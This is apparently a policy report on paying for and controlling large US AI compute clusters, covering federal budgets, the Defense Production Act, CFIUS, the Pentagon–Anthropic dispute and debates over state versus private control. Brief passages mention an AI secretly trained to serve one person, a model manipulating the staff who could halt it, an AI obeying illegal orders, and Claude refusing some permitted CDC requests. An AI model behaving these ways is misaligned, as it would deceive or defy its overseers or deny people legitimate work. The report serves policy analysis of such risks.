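| GDP | $33.0 trillion | 0.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Federal spending | $7.40 trillion | 2.7% | 6.6% | 14% |
| Federal revenue | $5.40 trillion | 3.7% | 9.1% | 19% |
| Deficit | $1.99 trillion | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Net interest | $1.05 trillion | 19% | 47% | 95% |
| Defense | about $965 billion | 21% | 51% | 104% |

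Congress could raise taxes instead of borrowing. Companies paid $293 billion of income tax in those ten months, and individuals paid $2.37 trillion. At that pace, raising another $200 billion a year would take a 57% increase in corporate income tax or a 7% increase in individual income tax. To raise $490 billion from companies alone, Congress would have to more than double what they pay.

Borrowing is politically easier but getting more expensive. The 10-year Treasury yield was 5.06% at the start of December, according to 24/7 Wall St., above the 4.1% CBO had forecast for 2026. Ma reports that more than $10 trillion of federal debt falls due within 12 months. Refinancing $10 trillion at a rate one percentage point higher adds $100 billion a year in interest, as much as the government would pay for a fifth of new AI capacity.

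The government also competes with the hyperscalers for lenders. The five companies issued about $160 billion of dollar debt in the first three quarters of 2026, a fifth as much as the Treasury raised by selling 10-, 20- and 30-year securities. On days when they announced new bonds, the 10-year Treasury yield rose about 0.04 percentage points more than on other days. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) attributes these findings to AMRO, an organization that monitors Asian economies. The study covered only 14 bond deals, and yields barely moved when the deals settled, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

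A public cluster that cost $200 billion a year would add about as much borrowing as the hyperscalers' bonds do now. If the companies built and borrowed less as a result, total borrowing might hardly change. If they kept building at the same rate, both they and the government would probably pay more to borrow.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as shares of the economy

Dollar comparisons with the 1940s and 1960s are misleading because the economy was much smaller then. The table therefore uses shares of GDP and converts them to dollars at today's GDP.

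| Spending | Share of GDP | At today's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $132 billion |
| Apollo program, 1966 | 0.4% | $132 billion |
| All of NASA, 1966 | about 0.8% | $264 billion |
| Comparable US spending by hyperscalers, 2026 | 0.9–1.5% | $285–490 billion |
| All capital expenditure by the four largest hyperscalers, 2026 | 2.2% | $730 billion |
| US defense, 1944 | 37.8% | $12.5 trillion |

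Private AI spending in the United States is therefore already two to four times as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project was at its peak. A new government project with that peak share of GDP would spend 27% to 46% as much as the hyperscalers are spending this year.

Sources give different figures for Apollo mainly because some count only the Moon program and others count all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* counts only Apollo, which received $3.0 billion in 1966, or 0.4% of GDP and 2.2% of federal spending. Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8% of GDP is for all of NASA, which took about 4.4% of the federal budget that year, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

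The definition doesn't explain the whole gap. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's total funding in 1966 as $4.5 billion, which would be about 0.6% of GDP. Anyone who proposes "Apollo-scale" spending should say which figure they mean, since the choice can double the budget.

The 1944 defense figure comes from a blog post by the investor Tunguz, which also gives 0.9% for the Manhattan Project. The 0.9% figure is probably too high, because it seems to count the project's entire cost of about $2 billion in a single year.

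Apollo also had an end date. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole program's cost at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, less than half of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026. Spending peaked three years before the first landing and then fell, whereas a cluster's owner has to keep spending to stop it from falling behind.

### What emergencies have allowed

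World War II shows how much the government can spend. If defense spending took the same share of GDP today as it did in 1944, it would be $12.5 trillion a year, about 25 times the upper estimate of comparable spending by the hyperscalers.

Debt held by the public peaked at 106% of GDP in 1946, according to The Next Web's *The US government and the AI industry are both betting on debt*. The United States entered World War II owing less than 50% of GDP, but by the third quarter of 2026 it already owed 98%. CBO expects debt to reach 120% of GDP by 2036 even without a national AI project, so the 1946 peak isn't a fixed limit. But a government that starts with more debt pays more in added interest when rates rise.

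Wartime leaders could also redirect American factories. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to military equipment. Many of the factories a cluster depends on are in Taiwan and South Korea, where Congress has no authority to redirect them.

The pandemic is a more recent precedent. CBO (2025) puts the deficit at 14.7% of GDP in 2020 and 12.0% in 2021. A deficit of 14.7% of GDP today would be about $4.9 trillion, or $2.9 trillion more than the government borrowed in fiscal 2026. The largest pandemic law, the CARES Act, provided about $2.2 trillion, and the Senate passed it 96 to 0 two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

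Congress can therefore approve enough money for two trillion-dollar clusters in weeks if nearly every member sees an emergency. But much of the pandemic money was payments and loans to households and businesses, which didn't require the government to build anything. Borrowing was also cheaper then. Ma reports that the average interest rate on federal debt has more than doubled since 2021, to 3.53%.

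### When suppliers have nothing left to sell

More money buys more computing power only if suppliers can make more equipment. A July 2026 Federal Reserve note describes the fast memory used with AI chips as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and most of the fast memory. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, US technology companies import practically all of their AI chips, mostly from TSMC in Taiwan.

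Private buyers have also reserved much of the future supply, including through Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments. Suppose private buyers spend $400 billion a year on equipment and the government spends another $200 billion. The table assumes that the companies keep their budgets the same and everyone pays the same price.

| | Before the government buys | Output can't grow | Output grows 25% |
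|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $400 billion | $600 billion | $600 billion |
| Price increase | none | 50% | 20% |
| Private purchases, at the old price | $400 billion | $267 billion | $333 billion |
| Government purchases, at the old price | none | $133 billion | $167 billion |

If output can't grow, the government gets a third of the equipment and the companies get a third less than before. The extra $200 billion goes to suppliers through higher prices. The country as a whole gains computing only if some of the equipment would otherwise have gone abroad. Compelling suppliers to fill government orders first could limit the price increase, but the companies would still have to wait for their chips.

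The result also depends on how long the government keeps buying. Suppliers are more likely to build new factories for five years of guaranteed orders than for one. Their willingness to expand for longer commitments helps a program that buys a steady share of new capacity more than one that tries to take the record quickly.

Public money also helps less when companies are short of equipment than when they are short of cash. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the leading AI companies' computing growth.

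### Cheap borrowing against paying customers

The government's borrowing advantage is largest against financially weaker companies. The Next Web reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, borrowed at 9.75% in April 2026, when the 10-year Treasury yield was 4.31%. That difference would save the government about $21 billion a year on a 10-gigawatt site costing $380 billion. The saving would be under $8 billion a year when compared with the 7% Oracle paid on its cheapest November bonds.

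At long-contract rates, a private owner renting the same site to customers would bring in $100 to $200 billion a year, while owning and running it would cost about $82 billion. A government that kept the site for its own research would have to raise the whole $82 billion through taxes or borrowing.

The government could rent out half the site for $50 to $100 billion a year, which would cover most or all of the cost. But its own project would then have only 5 gigawatts. The rent would also fall if demand for AI weakened, the same risk private owners take.

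### The case that a government could do it

The federal government's yearly revenue is more than seven times what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend on new assets in 2026. The government can raise taxes, borrow without pledging the cluster as security, and run the computers for years without making a profit. It can also pay for work that has no customers, such as weapons research or safety testing.

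These advantages are more than enough for the government to buy a fifth of new capacity, which even at $98 billion would cost about as much as 34 days of net interest on the debt. They are also enough for the largest single cluster, if Congress provides the money at the start and plans for the record size expected when the cluster opens. A trillion-dollar cluster and the interest during construction would raise the debt from 98% to about 102% of today's GDP.

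The government could afford to rent the country's existing chips or match the industry's yearly spending for a while. But either would need the kind of agreement Congress reached during World War II and in March 2020.

### The case that it couldn't

Debt is a strong objection to matching the industry year after year. The American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook* reports that CBO expects debt to reach 175% of GDP by 2056 under current law. Another $490 billion a year, rising with private spending, would push debt much higher. The objection is weaker against funding a single cluster and weaker still against buying a fifth of new capacity.

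Any project that needs funding for many years can lose political support. NASA's budget fell sharply after the mid-1960s even though Apollo succeeded, and an AI project would have no endpoint as clear as the Moon landing. Pooling faces a different political problem, because Congress would have to take computing away from companies and their customers all at once.

Delay hurts a government most when it is trying to build the largest cluster. If it takes a year to get the money and two more to build, a site that would have been the largest when Congress voted could be far from the largest when it opens. Buying a share of new capacity avoids this problem, since the government can order newer chips each year and doesn't need to have the largest cluster.

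Supply constrains every option except pooling. The government can outbid companies for equipment, so a shortage wouldn't stop it from getting a fifth of new capacity or even building the largest cluster. But if it tried to match the industry's spending while output stayed fixed, the two would split the same equipment at double the price.

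## How to tell who controls a cluster under each way of paying

Control of a cluster is really five separate powers, and different organizations often hold them. One question for each power shows who has it.

| Power | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Owning the assets | Who could sell the chips, building or land, or borrow against them? |
| Deciding whose work runs | If two teams want the same chips tomorrow, who chooses between them? |
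| Operating the site | Who hires the people with the keys and the administrator passwords? |
| Stopping it | Who can lawfully cut off its power, chips, permits or money? |
| Taking it over after default | If the owner or tenant stops paying, who can bring in a replacement? |

Different organizations may control the chips, the building and the power supply. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips but rents the buildings. Several organizations can also have the same kind of control at once, especially the ability to stop a site.

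### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Owns it | Decides whose work runs | Operates it | Can stop it | Takes over after default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler owns it, as at Fairwater | the company | the company, within its customers' contracts | the company | the company, its utility and regulators | no particular lender, if the debt is unsecured |
| A company leases it from a developer, as in Ohio | SB Energy owns the buildings; the chips need separate financing | OpenAI | SB Energy | permit agencies during construction; later rights not announced | a new tenant, a buyer or Nvidia |
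| The government owns it and a contractor runs it, as at Oak Ridge | the US government | the Energy Department, through its rules for sharing computer time | UT-Battelle | the department, or Congress by refusing money | the department can replace the contractor |
| A company owns it with a federal loan or guarantee | the borrower | the borrower or its tenant | the borrower or its contractor | the lender can hold back money during construction | for energy projects, the energy secretary |
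| A partly state-held company owns it | the company | the company | the company | the company; the state only if it has a veto | creditors, ahead of all shareholders |

A hyperscaler that owns its cluster comes closest to holding all five powers. But it has usually promised some of the computing to customers. Those contracts are mostly secret, so an outsider can't tell how many chips the company could switch to its own research next month without breaching them.

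In Ohio, the companies have published their roles but not the full terms. OpenAI plans to train new models and serve customers at the site, so it can choose between those two uses in a building it doesn't own. Its announcement doesn't cover when either side could end the lease early or switch off the computers.

Several public bodies can delay the Ohio campus even though they have lent it no money. The Ohio Power Siting Board has to approve the first gas plant and a roughly 50-mile power line, according to Data Center Frontier. In July 2026 the state's environmental agency found a water-quality filing incomplete and asked for more information. The campus is in FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permit reviews but doesn't waive any environmental law.

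### Government laboratories that contractors run

The Energy Department owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a company called UT-Battelle runs it. The University of Tennessee and the nonprofit Battelle set up the company for this purpose. The department uses the same arrangement, called a management and operating contract, at most of its laboratories.

The Oak Ridge contract is public. UT-Battelle hires the staff and buys the equipment, but the equipment belongs to the government. The Department of Energy grades the contractor every year, can order it to stop unsafe work, and can give the contract to someone else, as it did in 2000 when UT-Battelle replaced Lockheed Martin.

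The contractor can't use the computers however it likes either. On Frontier, up to 60% of the available time goes to projects that win INCITE, a yearly scientific competition open to researchers from universities, companies and other laboratories. The rest goes to the department's own priorities and to projects the laboratory chooses.

A national project could use the same kind of contract with very different rules for sharing the machine. The department could reserve an entire cluster for one secret training run without changing the owner or operator. A proposal for a "national laboratory model" therefore has to include rules for who gets computer time.

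### Loans and shareholdings

A government that lends to a builder has most of its power before it signs the loan and after the borrower defaults. It can set conditions before it releases the money. As long as the borrower meets those conditions, the borrower or its tenant decides what the cluster runs.

Under the 2005 law behind the Energy Department's loan guarantees, if the department has to repay a private lender after a default, it takes over that lender's rights. The energy secretary may then "complete, maintain, operate, lease, or otherwise dispose of" property the department acquires, or let the borrower continue if that serves the public interest. The law covers energy projects, so a loan for the computers themselves would probably need a new law with its own takeover terms.

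Shares can bring even less control. When the US government bought its stake in Intel, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

The government got much more control over U.S. Steel without buying any ordinary shares. Before Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, it agreed to give the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto some plant closures, moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, and transferring production abroad. A golden share in a data center company could include a veto over foreign tenants or a promise of computing for the government, but its terms would have to spell out those rights.

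### Whether the payer is in control

Meta decides what runs at its Hyperion site because it is the tenant, even though it put in only about 4% of the money at the start and bond investors supplied most of it. The site is good evidence against the claim that whoever pays for a cluster controls it.

The claim works better if "pays" means paying rent over many years, since Meta's rent will repay the bonds. But it still doesn't fit the Ohio campus's gas plants, where the funding is Japanese and the US government controls the power.

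Lenders rarely want to choose what a cluster is used for. They want the borrower to earn enough to repay them, so they ask for insurance, regular accounts and a say in changes to the lease. A bank might refuse to let a developer replace a creditworthy tenant with a riskier one, but it has no reason to care whether the creditworthy tenant is training a model or answering customers' questions.

Suppliers can have more influence than lenders over what goes into the building. Every AI chip on the Ohio campus has to come from Nvidia, so OpenAI can't fill spare racks there with the chip it designed for itself. A company that supplies an AI model can also restrict how customers use the model.

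Funders gain control over a cluster mainly when they ask for it before signing. A government that puts $10 billion into a site could demand a fifth of the computing time, its own security staff and a veto over new tenants.

### How the Defense Production Act works

A government can also get computing from a cluster it didn't pay to build. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. The law professor Farber (2026) wrote in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the law "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government". But the law doesn't let the president simply take a data center.

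Its best-known power is the priority rating, which moves an order up a company's queue:

1. A federal department decides that a program is necessary for national defense. Most defense orders get a DO rating. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense can give a few programs the top rating, DX.
2. The buyer sends the company an order with the rating and a delivery date. The company normally has 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order, or 15 for a DO order.
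3. The company has to accept unless an exception applies. For example, it may refuse if it doesn't sell the product or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale.
4. The company fills DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before ordinary ones, when it can't deliver everything on time.
5. The company passes the rating to its own suppliers, so an order for a data center can also speed up the transformers inside it.

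Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a month. It has DX orders for 50, DO orders for 30 and ordinary orders for 60. It fills all the rated orders and delivers only 20 of the 60 ordinary ones. If the DX orders rise to 90, the DO customers get 10 and the ordinary customers get none.

The DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for its AI project would have no legal force over a factory in Taiwan. The government could require Nvidia to fill government orders first, but only from the chips Nvidia can get.

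**Allocation.** The act also lets the president control how a scarce product is distributed. The government could tell cloud companies to reserve a fifth of their capacity for defense work, or limit how many chips each buyer may have. To control the civilian market this way, the president must find that the product is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian buyers.

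The government has used this power far less often than it has used priority ratings. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and medical gloves from leaving the country. Using it to divide up the nation's AI chips would be a much larger step.

According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), if a government project took most of the available computing, other developers might be unable to train frontier models, even though nobody had nationalized them. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that using the act in this way is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

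A rated order is a purchase, so the government has to pay for it. The company can't charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. Six months of 5 gigawatts would cost $25 to $50 billion at the rates in long contracts, or about $100 billion at short-term rates if the comparable order were a six-month rental. The government would need an appropriation for either amount.

Customers who lose their place in the queue may get no compensation. The act protects a supplier from damages if obeying a rated order makes it deliver late. In 1923 the Supreme Court also refused to compensate Omnia, which had lost a valuable steel contract when the government claimed the mill's whole output during World War I.

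A tenant has a stronger claim to compensation than an ordinary customer. In 1945 the court ruled that the government owed General Motors compensation for temporarily taking over part of a warehouse the company leased. By that reasoning, OpenAI would have a better claim if the government occupied a building the company leased in Ohio than if a rated order delayed the cloud computing it buys from another company.

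The original act let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take ownership of a private cluster today would need another law.

### Whether the act reaches data centers and AI models

The case that the act covers data centers is fairly strong. It applies to materials, services and "facilities", which it defines to include most buildings and services related to their use. A company such as Amazon already sells computing to anyone who can pay, so a rated order would be for something it normally supplies.

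A cluster that a company built only for itself is a harder case. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order for something it produces only for its own use if it has filled no outside orders for that product in the past two years. The department could change that rule, but the company could challenge the change in court.

AI models are the most disputed case. The government can argue that the act lets the president require a contract from anyone "capable" of performing it. If a company already provides a model and restricts its use only by contract, it is also capable of providing the model without the restriction.

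The company can reply that the restriction is one of its usual terms of sale, and that a priority rating moves a buyer up the queue but doesn't change those terms. Its argument would be stronger if the government wanted it to retrain the model to do something the current one refuses to do. That would be an order to create a new product, and the company could also object on free speech grounds.

Past uses of the Defense Production Act don't settle this question. The Biden administration used it to require AI developers to report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That requirement didn't oblige them to supply a model on the government's terms, and Trump revoked the executive order behind it after returning to office.

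Trump invoked the Defense Production Act again in June 2026, citing limits on weapons production and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The wording of his memorandum closely matches the part of the act that allows voluntary agreements between companies, so it is weak evidence that the government could compel an AI company to do anything.

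Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for helping favored industries. That history makes another broad use more likely, but it doesn't show that a court would accept this one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what a government can do as a customer rather than an owner. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses".

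Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still wouldn't allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over military decisions. He met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,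 2026), which decided part of the dispute.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to do without. After Anthropic refused on February 26, Hegseth chose the supply chain label, and he signed the formal designation on March 3. Talks continued, and on March 4 one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

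The government's measures have had different results in court:

| Measure | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law | an appeals court upheld it, 2–1, on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Label Anthropic a supply chain risk under an older law | Judge Lin struck it down on August 27 |
| Make every federal agency stop using Claude | Judge Lin blocked it |
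| Stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Require Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | threatened but not used |

Lin found that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier. She objected to the wider punishment, especially the ban on contractors whose work had nothing to do with the military.

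The appeals court considered the separate exclusion under the 2018 law. Its majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried that heavily restricted models could shut down during military operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

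The judges were partly concerned with different ways of stopping a model. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. But a model can also refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The Pentagon tests each new version of a model, so it could look for such refusals before using it.

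The Pentagon's worry about exceptions to Anthropic's rules was better founded. An under secretary said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That could be unworkable in a fast-moving operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for a wider role in military decisions.

The department's ability to switch suppliers turned out to be its most useful power. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and as of September it expected to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A customer with several suppliers can drop one in months. If only one company had a suitable model, the customer would have to accept that company's terms, build its own model or try to compel the company.

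Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that American companies could face punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

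On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to keep buying Claude.

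Owning a cluster wouldn't have prevented this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the model, not the computers. A government with 10 gigawatts of its own computers could still need a license to run a private company's model on them. To avoid outside restrictions, it would have to train its own model or buy one under a contract that grants the rights it wants.

### Foreign investors in Stargate

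Two of Stargate's four original investors, Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, are foreign. Their contracts, not their shares alone, determine whether they can choose what runs on the computers or see OpenAI's models. The January 2025 announcement didn't set out each investor's votes, vetoes or access to technical information.

The US government can review some foreign investments through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury secretary chairs. The committee's powers come from a different section of the Defense Production Act than priority ratings do.

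CFIUS can review a deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review some smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Such an investment usually qualifies for review if it gives the investor a board seat, access to secret technical information or a part in important decisions. An investor that only receives a share of the profits may fall outside the rules.

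The parties to a deal also generally have to notify CFIUS before closing if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor and the investor is buying at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. Whether this would apply to MGX depends on who owns MGX and how many votes it gets in a particular Stargate company.

Part of this system may not apply to a newly built data center, because the investor isn't buying an existing business. But CFIUS can still review some purchases and leases of land near military bases and other sensitive places. In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, to sell land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and remove the cryptocurrency-mining computers it had installed there.

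CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and can take another 45 to investigate. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal or order the investor to sell. Most deals that raise concerns don't get that far, because the investors accept conditions. For an AI cluster, CFIUS could ask them to:

- keep foreign staff away from the computers and model files
- let the government approve a director responsible for security
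- use only approved equipment suppliers
- report new tenants or let the government reject them

SoftBank has accepted similar conditions before. When it bought most of the American phone company Sprint in 2013, it gave the US government a say over one of Sprint's directors and some of its network equipment. The golden share in U.S. Steel also came out of a CFIUS review.

These conditions can give a government more say over security than the investors have, even if it has invested nothing. Outsiders may never learn about the conditions, because the law keeps CFIUS filings confidential. If the company is publicly traded, outsiders can look for clues in its stock market filings, which may disclose foreign investors' board seats and voting rights. A private special-purpose company may not disclose either.

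## Arguments over whether the state or companies should hold that control

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for public control in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does now. The state would hold at least two of the five powers, the power to decide whose work runs and the power to stop it. Private firms could still own and operate much of the cluster.

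Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that officials will step in once they see what AI can do. That prediction could be right even if public control is a bad idea, so the case for public control depends on the reasons he gives for it.

Others want the state to go further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) explained that nationalization meant seizing the companies, not rescuing them. The government would still have to compensate the owners.

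### Whether powerful AI is a weapon

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He expects it to bring superhuman hacking, stealthy drone swarms and new biological weapons. If he is right, a company developing superintelligence is running a weapons program, which democracies don't leave to companies.

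*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a blog post from July 2024, accepts that AI will be essential in war but denies that the government must therefore take over its development. Every tank and missile depends on electricity and steel, yet the government buys both from private industry and keeps only the last few steps secret, such as the blueprints for a bomber. The post treats AI as a similar input, which the military would have to combine with its own tools and secrets. As evidence, it cites a test of real software problems in which GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14 to 23% when another company's software guided it.

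One reader replied that AI has a bottleneck that electricity lacks. Training a leading model requires advanced chips and a cluster costing around $100 billion, but a rival who steals the trained model can skip that step. The software example is also dated. Models in 2026 often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a stolen model is much closer to a finished product than it was in 2024.

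The risk of theft is a good reason for the state to guard the models, but the state could do that without commanding the companies. The Pentagon already buys AI from companies as a customer, and it was able to turn to other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic. That arrangement will work less well if rising cluster costs leave only one or two suppliers.

### Who should be in command

Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command something so powerful. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and wouldn't need employees' help if AI had already replaced most of them. Armies could seize power too, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained them. He writes that AI companies' own safeguards collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI's board, which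 fired Sam Altman in November 2023 only for him to return within days.

Automation would also weaken the restraints on government. An AI system might follow its controller's illegal orders, which a human officer could refuse. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, warn that a political appointee who ran such a project for four years could have more power than any leader in history. They work at the security firm Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists for their report.

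They propose setting up checks before the project needs them, using the nuclear chain of command as a guide. Several people would have to approve each major decision independently, and nobody could work alone with an AI that was very good at persuasion. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Both proposals assume that Congress agrees on rules before it pays for the cluster, but it might not do so if it provides the money through a reconciliation bill.

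### Whether only a state can keep it secure

Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company can withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal its models. He thinks the researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and the data centers would need protection from physical attack.

Harris and Harris report that a $20,000 attack could put a multibillion-dollar site out of action for six months, although a fix would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. They also know of several teams studying whether builders could upgrade an existing data center to withstand the best-equipped spies, and the teams' preliminary answer is no. If the teams are right, pooling the companies' existing chips would still leave the government without buildings secure enough for its most sensitive work. Outsiders can't easily check these findings, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and the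 public version of the report is redacted.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question whether security requires a single project. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. A single project might have fewer weak points, but it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. They can't say which effect would be larger.

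Harris and Harris reply that investors won't pay for good enough security, so the government has to fund it directly. That is a convincing argument for public money, but the government could spend it on guards and secure buildings at private sites.

### Whether companies would race past safety problems

Competing companies may neglect safety because none of them wants to fall behind. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to delay a risky training run, even if that uses up part of its lead over China. Private companies could do this only if they all slowed down together, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow to make that happen. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle such decisions well.

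Hastings-Woodhouse argues for one project on the grounds that its leaders could set a single danger threshold for stopping work without worrying about a less careful American rival. By contrast, Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. They think regulation could limit the worst of the racing, though they acknowledge that good regulation is hard. A single American project would still be racing China.

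### The case against a single state project

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They call this very uncertain.

Their main worry is that nobody outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its mistakes. Someone inside might secretly train an AI that appeared to work normally but served one person. With several developers, more independent experts could notice. A single project would also have closer ties to the White House than each of several companies could, because there is only one president. And without competitors, it would have less reason to sell good AI to the public, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison.

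The government could reduce these risks by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by banning the project from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a government can change its policy, while a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive.

Pooling American computing could increase the US lead over China and leave more time to slow down later, but China might respond by pooling its own computing, trying harder to steal models or blockading Taiwan. Harris and Harris think China is already racing, and note that it announced a 1 trillion yuan AI investment within days of the Stargate announcement. The timing is only weak evidence that China was reacting to Stargate, because a plan that size usually takes longer to prepare. If China was reacting, a privately financed project was enough to prompt it.

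Even without a government decision, the cost of a cluster could also leave just one developer. Hadshar and Davidson reason that the market can support two if total revenue is more than double what one developer spends. The 10-gigawatt site priced earlier costs about $82 billion a year, so two developers with one site each would need combined revenue of more than $164 billion a year just to cover their computing. If the market could support only one, the choice would be between a private monopoly and a public one, and private control would lose the advantage of rivals checking each other.

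Some critics object to state control more generally. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, wants the state to referee and provide places to test new tools. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major technological revolutions always bring calls for political control. That history is a reason to be skeptical of the latest call, but it doesn't answer the claim that AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

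A project shared between countries would make it harder for one leader to take control. William MacAskill tentatively favors such a project in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty. Several democracies are less likely to all become authoritarian than a single democracy is. However, each country's legislature would have to approve its share of the money, and one refusal could leave a gap in the budget.

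### Safeguards for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. The paper proposes seven safeguards in case it does, including a way for junior staff to stop a training run:

1. A technical worker who suspects an extreme and imminent risk asks a designated colleague to halt the run. That colleague has no contact with the model during the shift, so the model can't manipulate them.
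2. The worker explains the halt to the project's internal compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. If the threat looks credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to resume. Before it agrees, the technical team has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is low enough.

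The president could also order a halt. Even without an emergency, the team would need the board's approval before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project and before giving it new permissions. Each approval would require more than a simple majority.

An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing AI safety experts in much the same way as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five members to the nuclear board, no more than three can belong to one party, and the Senate has to confirm them. The AI board would judge technical safety but wouldn't decide how to use AI against other countries.

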